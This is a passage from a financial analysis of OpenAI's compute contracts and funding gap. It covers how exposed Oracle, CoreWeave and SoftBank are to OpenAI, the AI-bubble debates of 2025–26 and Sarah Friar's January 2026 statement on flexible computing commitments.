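If OpenAI stays for all five years, Oracle's surplus is larger than the remaining rent, so an empty building would be costly but probably not ruinous. However, the chips would be old by then, and a new customer would probably want new ones. Oracle would have to decide whether to keep the buildings in use, which might mean spending another $100 billion or more.

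An early exit is much worse for Oracle, because it pays for the chips at the start and takes almost three years to earn the money back. This fits S&P's explanation, quoted by Koharki, that Oracle should be "harvesting cash flow at years three, four, five of their contracts". If OpenAI stopped paying after two years, Oracle could sell or rent out the two-year-old chips and claim the unpaid fees, though that claim might be worth little if OpenAI had run out of money.

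Dubitsky points out that OpenAI may also have exit rights that Oracle lacks in its own leases. Even a modest exit right would matter in the first three years.

### How much depends on OpenAI

Cape Fear Advisors searched Oracle's filings and found that Oracle does not name the customers in its backlog, so OpenAI's share is an outside estimate. S&P put it at about half of the $638 billion backlog in July 2026, or roughly $320 billion. Dubitsky put it at about 45% of the $664 billion backlog in August, or roughly $300 billion. Both estimates are close to the reported value of the OpenAI contract. Oracle must disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of its annual revenue, and it had none in the year to May 2026. That should change as the new data centres open. According to Dubitsky, S&P has said OpenAI could provide more than a third of Oracle's revenue by the financial year ending in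 May 2028.

Microsoft was more open, attributing about 45% of its backlog to OpenAI in January 2026. Bawa (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft's OpenAI exposure matches Oracle's. Only Oracle got downgraded* that credit markets treat Microsoft and Oracle very differently. Microsoft has the top credit rating, AAA, and can pay for much more of its building from its existing business than Oracle can. Backlog is a poor measure of possible losses, which depend on what a supplier has spent, or must still spend, to deliver the computing.

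CoreWeave depends less on OpenAI than Oracle does. Its backlog was $98.8 billion in mid-2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI's share would be at most 23%, based on its 2025 contracts worth up to $22.4 billion, unless it has signed more since. CoreWeave raises some of its money through a separate financing company. CoreWeave's auditor, Deloitte, named two especially difficult judgements in the accounts: whether that company belongs on CoreWeave's balance sheet, and whether CoreWeave's computing contracts are services or leases. Shareholders treat OpenAI as important to both suppliers, and CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's 6% on 8 October 2026 after a report of lower revenue at OpenAI.

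SoftBank is exposed to OpenAI as both an investor and a builder. It led OpenAI's $41 billion funding round in 2025 and later tried to borrow $10 billion using OpenAI shares as security. Dong reported that SoftBank had to reduce the loan to $6 billion because lenders found OpenAI, a private company, hard to value. If OpenAI's value fell, SoftBank would lose money on its shares and could find it harder to borrow against them.

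SoftBank's developer, SB Energy, is building for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas, and planned to raise money by listing its shares. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared SB Energy's backlog of about $439 billion with its 2025 revenue of $213.5 million. SB Energy expected only about $1 billion of that backlog to become revenue within two years, and described the total as "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions". It postponed the listing in September 2026 because investors would not accept the $50 billion valuation it wanted.

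### Could other customers take the capacity?

Oracle argues that it could find other uses for OpenAI's capacity. Its co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said it has more than 700 AI customers and can move capacity between them within hours, according to Rallies' *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*. In the quarter to May 2026, four customers each signed contracts for more than $8 billion, The Next Web reported. Customers have also begun to bear more of the cost. In June, Oracle (2026) put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts at $75 billion. These terms seem to apply mainly to newer contracts, so they may do little to protect Oracle on its 2025 OpenAI contract.

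Oracle's recent sales give some idea of how long it would take to replace OpenAI's $300 billion contract. Its backlog grew by $85 billion in the quarter to May 2026. At that pace, replacing the contract would take about a year, provided that none of the new contracts came from OpenAI itself. In the following quarter Oracle signed a little over $30 billion of AI contracts, and at that pace it would take about two and a half years.

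The answer also depends on why OpenAI left. If it lost customers to Anthropic, its main competitor, Anthropic would need more computing power and might take over some of the same data centres. Anthropic already buys on this scale, having agreed in August 2026 to pay up to about $44.6 billion to Nscale, another data-centre company. But if demand for AI fell everywhere, Oracle would be looking for new customers when every other supplier was too, and the resale value of its chips would probably fall. Altman told Samsung executives in October 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic were "actually driving major demand growth", according to a Korean newspaper quoted by Dubitsky.

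Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own services, which S&P considers an important advantage over Oracle. But according to Dong, S&P expects that OpenAI's collapse would seriously damage their balance sheets too.

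## Autumn 2025: the first warnings of a bubble

Investors began to worry about an AI bubble before OpenAI's suppliers did most of this borrowing, and Altman encouraged the discussion. At a dinner with reporters in mid-August 2025, he said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Warns of AI Bubble Amid Soaring Industry Investment* (2025). He added that AI was also the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He compared the mood to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors bid up internet companies whose shares crashed between 2000 and 2002. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the valuations of some three-person start-ups "insane".

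Altman told the same reporters that someone would lose a "phenomenal amount of money" on AI, but that OpenAI would still spend trillions of dollars on data centres. Technology shares fell after his remarks. At the time, OpenAI was negotiating a sale of existing shares that valued it at $500 billion, up from $300 billion a few months earlier, according to EMSNow's *Is the AI bubble about to pop?*. By early October, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also spoke of a kind of "industrial bubble", though he said the investment would prove worthwhile, according to Fortune (2025).

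### Four different claims

People who spoke of a bubble that autumn made at least four different claims, any of which could be true without the others. For example, share prices could fall by half while every data centre stayed busy.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices are too high | Profits fall short of what investors expected | Profits grow enough to justify the prices |
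| Companies are building too much capacity | Idle chips and falling rental prices | Shortages continue as new capacity opens, at prices that cover its cost |
| Suppliers are paying for their own sales | Suppliers' money funds a large part of what customers buy | Customers pay mostly from their own revenue or with outsiders' money |
| Too many suppliers depend on OpenAI, which loses money | OpenAI cuts orders or misses payments, and nobody else wants the capacity | OpenAI's revenue catches up with its bills, or other customers step in |

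Much of this evidence did not exist yet. Oracle's contract was not due to start until 2027, and OpenAI's revenue would keep growing quickly until the second half of 2026. Both sides therefore relied heavily on forecasts and comparisons with the dot-com years.

### Share prices

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, said share prices looked "stretched" on several measures, particularly for technology companies focused on AI (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025*, 2025).

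Two of its measures gave different results. American shares were about as expensive as at the peak of the dot-com boom by the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, which compares share prices with average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. The forward price-to-earnings ratio, which compares prices with the profits analysts expect over the next year, was 25 for the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. That was high but below the dot-com level.

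The ten-year measure makes any fast-growing company look expensive, because it includes the small profits of its early years. The forward measure avoids that problem but depends on accurate profit forecasts. At a ratio of 25, investors pay $100 for $4 of expected profit. If the profit turns out to be $3, they have paid about 33 times earnings. People who feared a bubble doubted the forecasts, so the forward ratio was weak evidence against one.

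The committee thought prices could fall if AI improved or spread more slowly than investors expected, if competition increased, or if power, data or materials ran short. It also mentioned breakthroughs that could change how much infrastructure AI needs. A much more efficient model might help OpenAI but badly hurt a company that had borrowed to build data centres.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave a similar warning on 14 October. In its report on financial stability, it used its staff's valuation models to judge that the prices of shares and other risky assets were "well above fundamentals" (IMF, 2025). Seven companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, made up 33% of the S&P 500 (The Irish Times, *Stock market 'concentration risk' now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns*, 2025), so a pension fund that tracked the index had a third of its money in them. The technology sector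 had been about as large a part of the index in the dot-com years, but the largest few companies had made up a smaller share.

The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, wrote in *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts* (2025) that high profit expectations often go unmet when a new general-purpose technology arrives. But he did not expect a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis. In a Reuters interview republished by Carrier Management (2025), he said that AI investment had grown by less than 0.4% of US GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% during the dot-com boom from 1995 to 2000, and that cash-rich technology companies were paying for the investment. "This is not financed by debt," he said, so a fall in prices would hurt shareholders without necessarily damaging banks.

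Other optimists made similar arguments. The Swiss bank UBS, which was recommending AI shares to its clients, noted in *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* that the leading AI companies traded at about 35 times expected profits, compared with about 60 times for the internet leaders of the late 1990s. UBS expected the four biggest technology companies to have $203 billion of cash left in 2025 after all their investment. Matt Calkins, head of the software company Appian, told Quartz in *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* that most of the spending came from a few firms that "can afford to lose the money".

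This description fit Microsoft well but Oracle poorly. The month Gourinchas spoke, banks were arranging the $38 billion of loans for Vantage's two campuses. By late November, OpenAI's partners had taken on about $96 billion of debt, according to a Financial Times analysis covered by Fortune (2025). Even the richest companies had begun to borrow more. Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together sold $70 billion of bonds in October and November, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tech giants are frantically issuing bonds, is OpenAI next?* (2025).

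The comparison with 1999 also left out OpenAI, which had no price-to-earnings ratio because it had no profit. Its $500 billion valuation was about 25 times the annualized revenue it expected to reach by the end of the year.

The IMF's view of debt had shifted by January 2026. In *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), it expected frequent upgrades of AI equipment to require "significant additional debt financing". It still found that price-earnings ratios had risen less than in the dot-com boom, but it put investment in information technology at about the same share of GDP as in those years. Gourinchas's smaller figure is compatible with this because it measured the increase since 2022, not the level.

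### Shortages of computing power

Computing power was scarce at the time, which people who thought companies were building too much had to explain. Altman said OpenAI was limiting how much customers could use its products and delaying new features because it lacked capacity. Microsoft expected its cloud shortages to last until at least June 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm that follows the company.

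These shortages are strong evidence that there was no glut in 2025, but much weaker evidence about 2028, when far more capacity would be open. OpenAI was one of Microsoft's biggest customers, so its growth was part of the reason Microsoft was short of capacity.

A free product can also run short of capacity even if few of its users would pay enough to cover its cost. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the White House in October that the company had more than 800 million weekly users and that most of them paid nothing. HSBC estimated that about 5% of users, or roughly 40 million people, had a paid subscription. At $20 a month, the price of the standard plan, they would bring in $9.6 billion a year. Renting one gigawatt under the Oracle contract costs about $13 billion a year, and OpenAI used about 1.9 GW in 2025. Sales to businesses and developers had to cover much of the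 difference, and investors had to cover the rest.

Altman argued in November that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk for OpenAI than having too much. This is plausible, given how long data centres take to build, but it depends on how cheaply OpenAI could cancel capacity it didn't need.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and AMD's offer of nearly free shares made circular financing the most discussed of the four claims. Critics feared that such deals would make demand look larger than it was, because a sale paid for with the supplier's own money still counts as revenue. Higher revenue raises the supplier's share price, which makes it easier for the supplier to invest in more customers. If a customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and future sales to that customer.

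UBS estimated how much of Nvidia's 2026 revenue would be funded by Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. If OpenAI installed the first gigawatt of computing capacity in the second half of the year, Nvidia would sell about $35 billion of equipment for it, or up to 13% of the $272 billion in revenue that analysts expected. Nvidia's $10 billion investment would therefore fund less than 4% of its revenue.

On those figures, Nvidia did not need circular deals to reach its 2026 forecast, and it had not yet signed the OpenAI agreement. But the calculation covers only one gigawatt. If OpenAI had later installed three gigawatts in a year, Nvidia would have sold it about $105 billion of equipment and invested $30 billion in the company.

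Many critics compared these deals with the telecom boom. In the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to young telephone companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. The telephone companies built networks for traffic that grew more slowly than they had forecast. Many went bankrupt in 2001 and 2002, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and the orders.

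Like those telephone companies, OpenAI was losing money, ordering for demand it expected years later, and getting help from its suppliers to pay. But Nvidia planned to buy shares instead of making loans, so OpenAI would never have to repay the money and would be less likely to go bankrupt. Nvidia was not necessarily safer than Lucent had been, because shareholders are paid after lenders if a company fails. UBS also noted that Nvidia would pay in stages as the project progressed, while telecom suppliers had often made fixed commitments in advance.

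The comparison fits other parts of OpenAI's supply chain better. Oracle and its landlords were borrowing to build data centres for a customer that might not be able to pay, much as the telephone companies had borrowed to lay cable for traffic that might not come. A surplus of data centres could also be more wasteful than a surplus of fibre-optic cable, because cable laid in 2000 could carry traffic for decades, while AI chips probably lose most of their value within several years. The buildings and power connections last longer than the chips.

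### One customer's losses

Warnings about OpenAI itself became more prominent as its contracts grew. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Financial Times in October that OpenAI was in no position to make such commitments. He added that many large companies now had a lot at stake in its success.

OpenAI did not publish accounts, but Microsoft's results on 29 October gave outsiders an idea of its losses. Microsoft used the equity method, under which an investor with a large minority stake records its share of the other company's profit or loss. For the three months to September, it recorded a charge of $4.1 billion for OpenAI. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told an analyst that the increase came entirely from its share of OpenAI's losses, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*. Firoz Valliji, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein,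 used the 32.5% stake that Microsoft had previously disclosed to estimate the whole loss, as Deep News reported in *Microsoft's Financial Report Suggests OpenAI May Have Incurred $12 Billion Loss*:

$4.1 billion ÷ 0.325 ≈ $12.6 billion

The Register, a technology news site, put the loss at $11.5 billion. It seems to have divided the $3.1 billion reduction in Microsoft's net income by the 27% stake that Microsoft held after OpenAI's restructuring. Valliji's method is better, because the $3.1 billion appears to be an after-tax figure and the restructuring happened after the quarter ended.

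A loss of $12.6 billion in three months was almost as much as the $13 billion of revenue that OpenAI reportedly expected for the whole year. The loss may not all have been cash, because a net loss can include revaluations of a company's financial obligations, which may be very large when the company's valuation is rising quickly.

Two days later, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to $1.4 trillion in spending. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied, according to Ma (2025). He then said "Enough" and cut the discussion short.

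### The "backstop"

Friar caused a larger controversy on 5 November, at a Wall Street Journal event. She said OpenAI was looking for banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments to help finance chips. Asked what governments could do, she described "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). When the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." She also said there was nothing to announce.

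Friar explained that a guarantee would lower the interest rate and let a borrower finance more of the project with debt. In a hypothetical example, lenders will cover 70% of a $50 billion data centre at 8% interest. The builder borrows $35 billion, pays $2.8 billion of interest in the first year and has to find the other $15 billion elsewhere. With a government guarantee, lenders might cover 90% at 5%. The builder then borrows $45 billion, pays $2.25 billion of interest in the first year and has to find $5 billion elsewhere, while taxpayers take on the risk of the $45 billion loan.

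Friar corrected herself on LinkedIn the same day. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that government and the private sector both needed to help build American industrial capacity.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, responded on 6 November, writing that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", according to Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says no federal bailout for AI* (2025). He said the United States had at least five major companies developing the most advanced models, and others would replace any that failed.

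Altman published a long statement within hours, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix. He expected annualized revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of the year and reach hundreds of billions by 2030. He compared this with the $1.4 trillion of commitments, and said that OpenAI might borrow more or sell more shares to pay for them. According to CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025), he also expected income from businesses, consumer devices, robotics and the sale of computing power to other companies.

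The $20 billion was annualized revenue, so it was consistent with the $13 billion Gerstner had mentioned for the whole year. But it was about a ninth of the $175 billion a year that the commitments would cost on average.

Sacks and Altman were both confident that the AI industry could survive without OpenAI, but the industry's survival would not protect suppliers like Oracle that had signed long leases to serve OpenAI.

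Critics soon found that OpenAI had recently asked for government help. In a letter on 27 October, Lehane had urged the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. He had also proposed "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand America's industrial base. Altman replied that these proposals were for the whole industry, not OpenAI in particular, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025). He had acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for chip factories, but considered these different from guarantees for data centres.

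Altman's denial was accurate in a narrow sense. The letter proposed loan guarantees mainly for manufacturers of products such as copper, transformers and chip materials. But the tax credit would have subsidised data centres, and OpenAI would have been one of the main beneficiaries even if its suppliers had claimed it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the White House on 18 November whether it planned any such support. She suspected that OpenAI was tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that the government would have to rescue it. The letter and Friar's remark show that OpenAI wanted public money to make building cheaper, but they are not evidence that it was trying to force a rescue.

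### HSBC's $207 billion gap

On 24 November, HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030, even though the bank's analysts predicted very fast growth, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*. The analysts had updated their model to include OpenAI's new contracts with Microsoft and Amazon.

| | Late 2025 | HSBC's assumption for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
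| Users | About 800 million | 3 billion |
| Share of users who pay | About 5% | 10% |
| OpenAI's share of consumer AI revenue | About 71% | 56% |
| OpenAI's share of business AI revenue | About 50% | 37% |

HSBC expected the consumer market to reach $129 billion a year by 2030 and the business market $386 billion. OpenAI would take about $72 billion and $143 billion of these, close to the $213.6 billion total revenue in HSBC's model. About two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue would therefore come from businesses, although most discussion of the estimate was about ChatGPT subscribers. HSBC left Google out of its consumer market shares, which may have inflated OpenAI's share.

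HSBC assumed that OpenAI would spend $792 billion on renting computing power between the second half of 2025 and the end of 2030. The bill for 2030 would be $206.8 billion, or 97% of that year's revenue, before staff and other costs. HSBC expected about a third of OpenAI's planned 36 GW to be running by then, which implies a rent of roughly $17 billion per gigawatt a year. That is about 30% more than the Oracle contract seems to cost, so HSBC may have been too pessimistic about prices.

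In its model, HSBC projected that OpenAI would burn about $282 billion of cash by 2030. Against this, it counted $26 billion from Nvidia's investments and the sale of AMD shares, $24 billion of unused credit and share facilities, and $17.5 billion of available cash. That leaves a shortfall of about $215 billion, close to the gap HSBC published.

The result depends heavily on the share of users who pay. If 20% of users paid instead of 10%, OpenAI would collect another $194 billion by 2030, nearly enough to close the gap. By the same arithmetic, if the share stayed at 5%, OpenAI would collect roughly $97 billion less and the gap would grow to about $300 billion. An extra 500 million users would add only $36 billion. If OpenAI's share of the business market in 2030 were 27% instead of 37%, its revenue would be $39 billion lower in that year alone.

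HSBC called AI a "megacycle" and did not predict that it would fail. It argued that even a small increase in productivity would be worth a great deal in a world economy of more than $110 trillion. If so, the data centres could be useful to society, but most of the benefit might go to OpenAI's customers and competitors.

The $792 billion was also more than the $625–640 billion that OpenAI had firmly committed to pay under its 2025 contracts, some of it due after 2030. Older contracts with Microsoft may explain part of the difference, but HSBC probably included a lot of capacity that OpenAI could still turn down.

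The analysts recognised this problem and described OpenAI's flexibility to adjust its commitments as an "unknown parameter", according to PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*. They thought the larger suppliers might agree to reduce their contracts, since less capacity would be better for everyone than a customer that ran out of cash. Smaller companies that specialise in AI computing, such as CoreWeave, would find this harder. If OpenAI could cut its computing bill by about 26% without losing revenue, it would close the whole financing gap.

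## January 2026: Sarah Friar's statement and the reaction to it

HSBC's analysts did not know how far OpenAI could cut its computing contracts. Friar addressed the subject in a blog post on 18 January 2026, eight weeks after their estimate. She wrote that OpenAI has to commit to computing power years in advance but usage grows unevenly, so the company sometimes has more capacity than its customers need and sometimes less. To manage this, she wrote, OpenAI keeps its balance sheet light, works with partners instead of owning, makes contracts flexible "across providers and hardware types", and commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals".

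At the time, OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $100 billion at a valuation of perhaps $830 billion, according to The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026*. Within days of the post, Friar told Fox that a stock-market listing was "a question of when", as Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*. Potential investors were therefore an obvious audience for the post, but Friar included no contract terms in it that they could check.

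### A light balance sheet

OpenAI's balance sheet stays light if the company borrows little and its supply contracts are either for services or are leases that have not begun. OpenAI had published no accounts by January, but *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025), a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times, cited people close to the company who said it had little debt. OpenAI also had an unused $4 billion credit line from several American banks. Later reporting supports this account. OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities at the end of March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*.

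A senior OpenAI executive summed up the strategy to the Financial Times as "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?" The partners' roughly $96 billion of debt included $38 billion for Vantage's campuses, a loan that banks were still negotiating in late November.

The lack of debt may also reflect what lenders would accept. OpenAI executives had said they planned to borrow heavily, but people close to the company told IFR in January that it was unlikely to do so until its position improved, and one banker called the idea "totally unrealistic". According to Business Chief's *Open AI CFO*, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that computing power requires "foresight, commitment and the balance sheet to support it". OpenAI relied mostly on its suppliers' balance sheets for that support.

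### Partnering: the SB Energy agreement

In a partnering contract, another company owns the site, raises most of the money to build it and charges OpenAI for its use. OpenAI had announced such a deal with SoftBank's developer, SB Energy, nine days before the post. It agreed to lease a 1.2 GW data centre in Milam County, Texas, which SB Energy would build and operate (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, and Ares, an investment firm, had separately put in $800 million. OpenAI also supplied the data-centre design, which it and SB Energy planned to use for further sites.

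OpenAI's $500 million was small compared with the likely cost of the data centre. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a complete 1.2 GW site would cost $60 billion. By Huang's figure, chips would account for about $36 billion of that, leaving $24 billion for the buildings, power supply and other equipment. OpenAI's investment equals about 2% of that $24 billion, and it went into SB Energy as a whole, not only the Texas site. The companies did not say who would buy the chips.

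OpenAI therefore got a data centre built to its own design without having to finance it. But this contract was openly a lease, and Morrison Foerster (2026), SoftBank's law firm, also described it as one. Because it covers a named site, OpenAI will probably have to record a liability once SB Energy hands the site over, so partnering does not always keep the balance sheet light. The companies did not publish the rent. If it is 10% of the $24 billion a year for ten years, the liability would be about $16 billion at a discount rate of 8%, more than twenty times the lease liabilities that OpenAI reportedly had in March 2026.

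The arrangement also differs from OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas. There, the investment firm Blue Owl and the developer Crusoe borrowed about $10 billion from JPMorgan through a joint company, and Oracle's payments on a 17-year lease are meant to repay the loan, according to The Irish Times. If Oracle stops paying, JPMorgan can take the site but has no claim on Blue Owl or Crusoe. In Milam County, OpenAI rents the site directly rather than through Oracle, so SB Energy and its lenders depend on a company that loses money. This may help explain why Nvidia partly guaranteed the financing when OpenAI and SB Energy repeated the model in Ohio in August 2026. The Ohio lease runs for ten years, according to Axios's *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

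SB Energy also agreed to become a major customer of OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026) described the deal as one of a growing number of connected investments that worried people who feared weak demand for AI. OpenAI now owned part of a company that was both its landlord and its customer, and SoftBank had invested in both companies. The shared ownership would make a downturn worse for OpenAI, because if it could not pay its rent, its stake in SB Energy would lose value just when it needed cash.

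In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was developing its own server chips and data-centre facilities to control what it spent on renting. By spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI had largely dropped the idea of building its own Stargate sites and preferred to lease.

### Flexibility across providers and hardware

A flexible contract can let the customer use other suppliers, switch to a newer or cheaper chip, or move work from one site to another. None of these rights reduces the amount the customer has agreed to pay.

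OpenAI's 2025 contracts with Microsoft's competitors showed that it was free to use other suppliers. According to Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending*, it had also added Cerebras, whose chips run AI models very quickly, to speed up its coding product, Codex. Friar wrote that OpenAI trains its best models on premium hardware and uses cheaper machines for routine work. In OpenAI Podcast's *State of the AI Industry* (2026), released the day after her post, she said that OpenAI could, for example, run a coding product on a fast chip and charge more for the subscription.

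There was much less evidence about rights to switch hardware within a contract. CoreWeave filed its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI at the SEC but blacked out the terms it considered confidential. The far larger Oracle and Microsoft contracts were not public.

This flexibility has limits. If OpenAI rented one gigawatt from each of two suppliers on take-or-pay terms, at $13 billion a year each, but needed only 1.2 GW, it could choose the better machines for every task but would still owe $26 billion a year. Having two suppliers would protect it if one were late and strengthen its position in negotiating the next contract. OpenAI would save money on the existing contracts only if a supplier agreed to accept less.

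Friar claimed a related benefit, "compute certainty", meaning that OpenAI could count on having the capacity it planned for. This is valuable in a shortage, but it partly conflicts with the freedom to cancel, because suppliers reserve capacity for a customer who has promised to pay for it. IFR wrote that OpenAI might find it hard to reduce or delay its payments, since investors were already criticising some suppliers for taking so much risk on one client. The first real tests of the contracts came in the months after February.

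### Capital in tranches

A tranche is one portion of a sum that is released in stages. In a supply contract, buying in tranches would normally mean placing a small binding order with options to buy more later. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) took Friar to mean that OpenAI tied its investments to growth milestones, but she did not name any milestones or say who would judge whether OpenAI had reached them.

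The AMD contract fits Friar's description, since it commits OpenAI to only one of six gigawatts. The CoreWeave contracts partly fit, because OpenAI added to them in May and September 2025 instead of ordering everything in March. But the two largest contracts, with Oracle and Microsoft, account for $550 billion of the roughly $610 billion that OpenAI had promised to cloud companies. Unless those contracts have stages that outsiders cannot see, which they may, OpenAI had committed about 90% of the money in two steps.

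Friar may have been describing cash payments. OpenAI generally pays as suppliers deliver, so it spends the money in stages even when the total is fixed. This reading would make her statement accurate but would not support her further claim that OpenAI avoids "locking in more of the future than the market has earned".

On the podcast, Friar acknowledged a "timing mismatch". She already had to decide how much computing OpenAI would need in 2028, 2029 and 2030, because nobody would build the data centres without orders, but sales in early 2026 are a poor guide to demand that far ahead. Suppliers have the same problem. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia often has to order parts more than a year in advance under contracts it cannot cancel, and it warned investors that it could be left with too much stock if customers cut back. If OpenAI commits only in tranches, someone else has to take the risk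 on the rest. OpenAI still kept a good deal of risk itself. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reported in *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans* that by April 2026 Friar had privately voiced concern about the company's exposure to computing costs.

### Does revenue follow computing power?

Friar also argued that more computing power brings more revenue. She wrote that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, measured by its revenue, "directly tracks available compute". The last column below divides her revenue figures by her capacity figures.

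| End of year | Computing power | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2bn | $10bn |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6bn | $10bn |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | Over $20bn | About $10.5bn |

Revenue and computing capacity did grow at nearly the same rate. The Decoder put revenue for the whole of 2025 at $13.1 billion, months before the press reported on audited accounts. If capacity rose steadily from 0.6 to 1.9 GW that year, it averaged 1.25 GW, so OpenAI earned about $10.5 billion per gigawatt, a ratio similar to the earlier ones. The early ratios are imprecise because the capacity figures are rounded. A capacity of "0.2 GW" in 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, which would put that year's revenue per gigawatt between $8 billion and $13 billion.

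Three data points in which two quantities rise together cannot show which one drives the other. Any two quantities that triple every year keep the same ratio, whatever the connection between them. A restaurant chain that opens a new branch whenever its existing ones fill up will see its sales rise with its number of tables, but that doesn't mean doubling the tables would double sales.

Friar said OpenAI earned more whenever it got more capacity because customers were waiting. She wrote that more computing power in those years would have led to "faster customer adoption and monetization". On the podcast she said OpenAI was "absolutely constrained on compute" and was holding back products and models for lack of it.

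But she also said there that OpenAI tries to match its investment in computing to the pace of its revenue. In that case revenue drives capacity, at least in part, and the ratio stays constant because OpenAI plans it that way. Better models could also drive both, since they attracted customers as well as investors whose money paid for more computing.

The shortage was probably real, since OpenAI was limiting how much customers could use its products. How much revenue it cost OpenAI is less clear, because some of the extra capacity would have gone to training new models, which earns nothing at first, and some to free users. A better test would compare revenue growth just before and just after a large data centre opened, counting only the capacity that served paying customers. OpenAI has not published the figures needed for this comparison.

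The Economist saw the same pattern as a problem. Computing was by far OpenAI's largest cost, and it had stayed "tightly coupled to revenue", while investors in a software company usually hope that sales will grow faster than costs. At the Oracle contract's rent of about $13 billion per gigawatt a year, OpenAI would lose $2.5 billion on a gigawatt that brings in $10.5 billion, and $25 billion on ten of them, before paying any staff. Some of its older capacity may be cheaper, and part of each gigawatt trains models that earn money later. But at these prices, OpenAI needs revenue to grow faster than computing power.

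In its own plans, OpenAI assumes this will happen. It expected about $200 billion of revenue in 2030, and HSBC expected it to have roughly 12 GW by then, which works out to almost $17 billion per gigawatt, about 60% more than in 2025. Friar described several ways to reach that level, including advertising to free users, higher prices for demanding work and a share of the income from drugs that customers discover with OpenAI's models. All of these were still new or only planned.

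Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who appeared on the podcast with Friar, proposed judging whether there is a bubble by counting API calls, the requests that other companies' software sends to AI models, and ignoring share prices. He pointed out that internet traffic showed no bubble in the dot-com years. This is a weak defence of spending on data centres, because many telephone companies went bankrupt in those years even though traffic kept growing. Use of AI could also keep rising while the companies that supply it earn too little to repay their lenders.

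Friar defined a bubble more strictly, as companies investing ahead of demand, and said OpenAI was investing "if anything behind demand". That may have been true of the capacity it had in January 2026, but it could not yet have been true of the capacity she was ordering for 2030.

### How the press read the post

Reuters reported the post with little comment, as Kalia (2026) did in *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*. Other outlets linked it to the previous autumn's arguments. ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* discussed it alongside fears of a bubble and the contracts with Oracle, Nvidia and AMD, and Neowin presented it as a reply to doubts that revenue could justify those contracts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* suggested that a cynic could see it as damage control.

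Several of these articles confused the figures. ITPro wrote that OpenAI made $20 billion in 2025, which overstates the year's revenue by about half because Friar's number was annualized. Tom's Hardware reported spending of $22 billion and sales of $9 billion, and concluded that OpenAI lost 69 cents for every dollar it took in. That result fits sales of about $13 billion and a shortfall of $9 billion, so the site seems to have mistaken the shortfall for the sales. SiliconANGLE wrote that OpenAI expected a $17 billion loss in 2026, but the forecast was for cash burn. The accounting loss could be much larger, as Microsoft's results had suggested in October.

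### The cash-burn forecast for 2026

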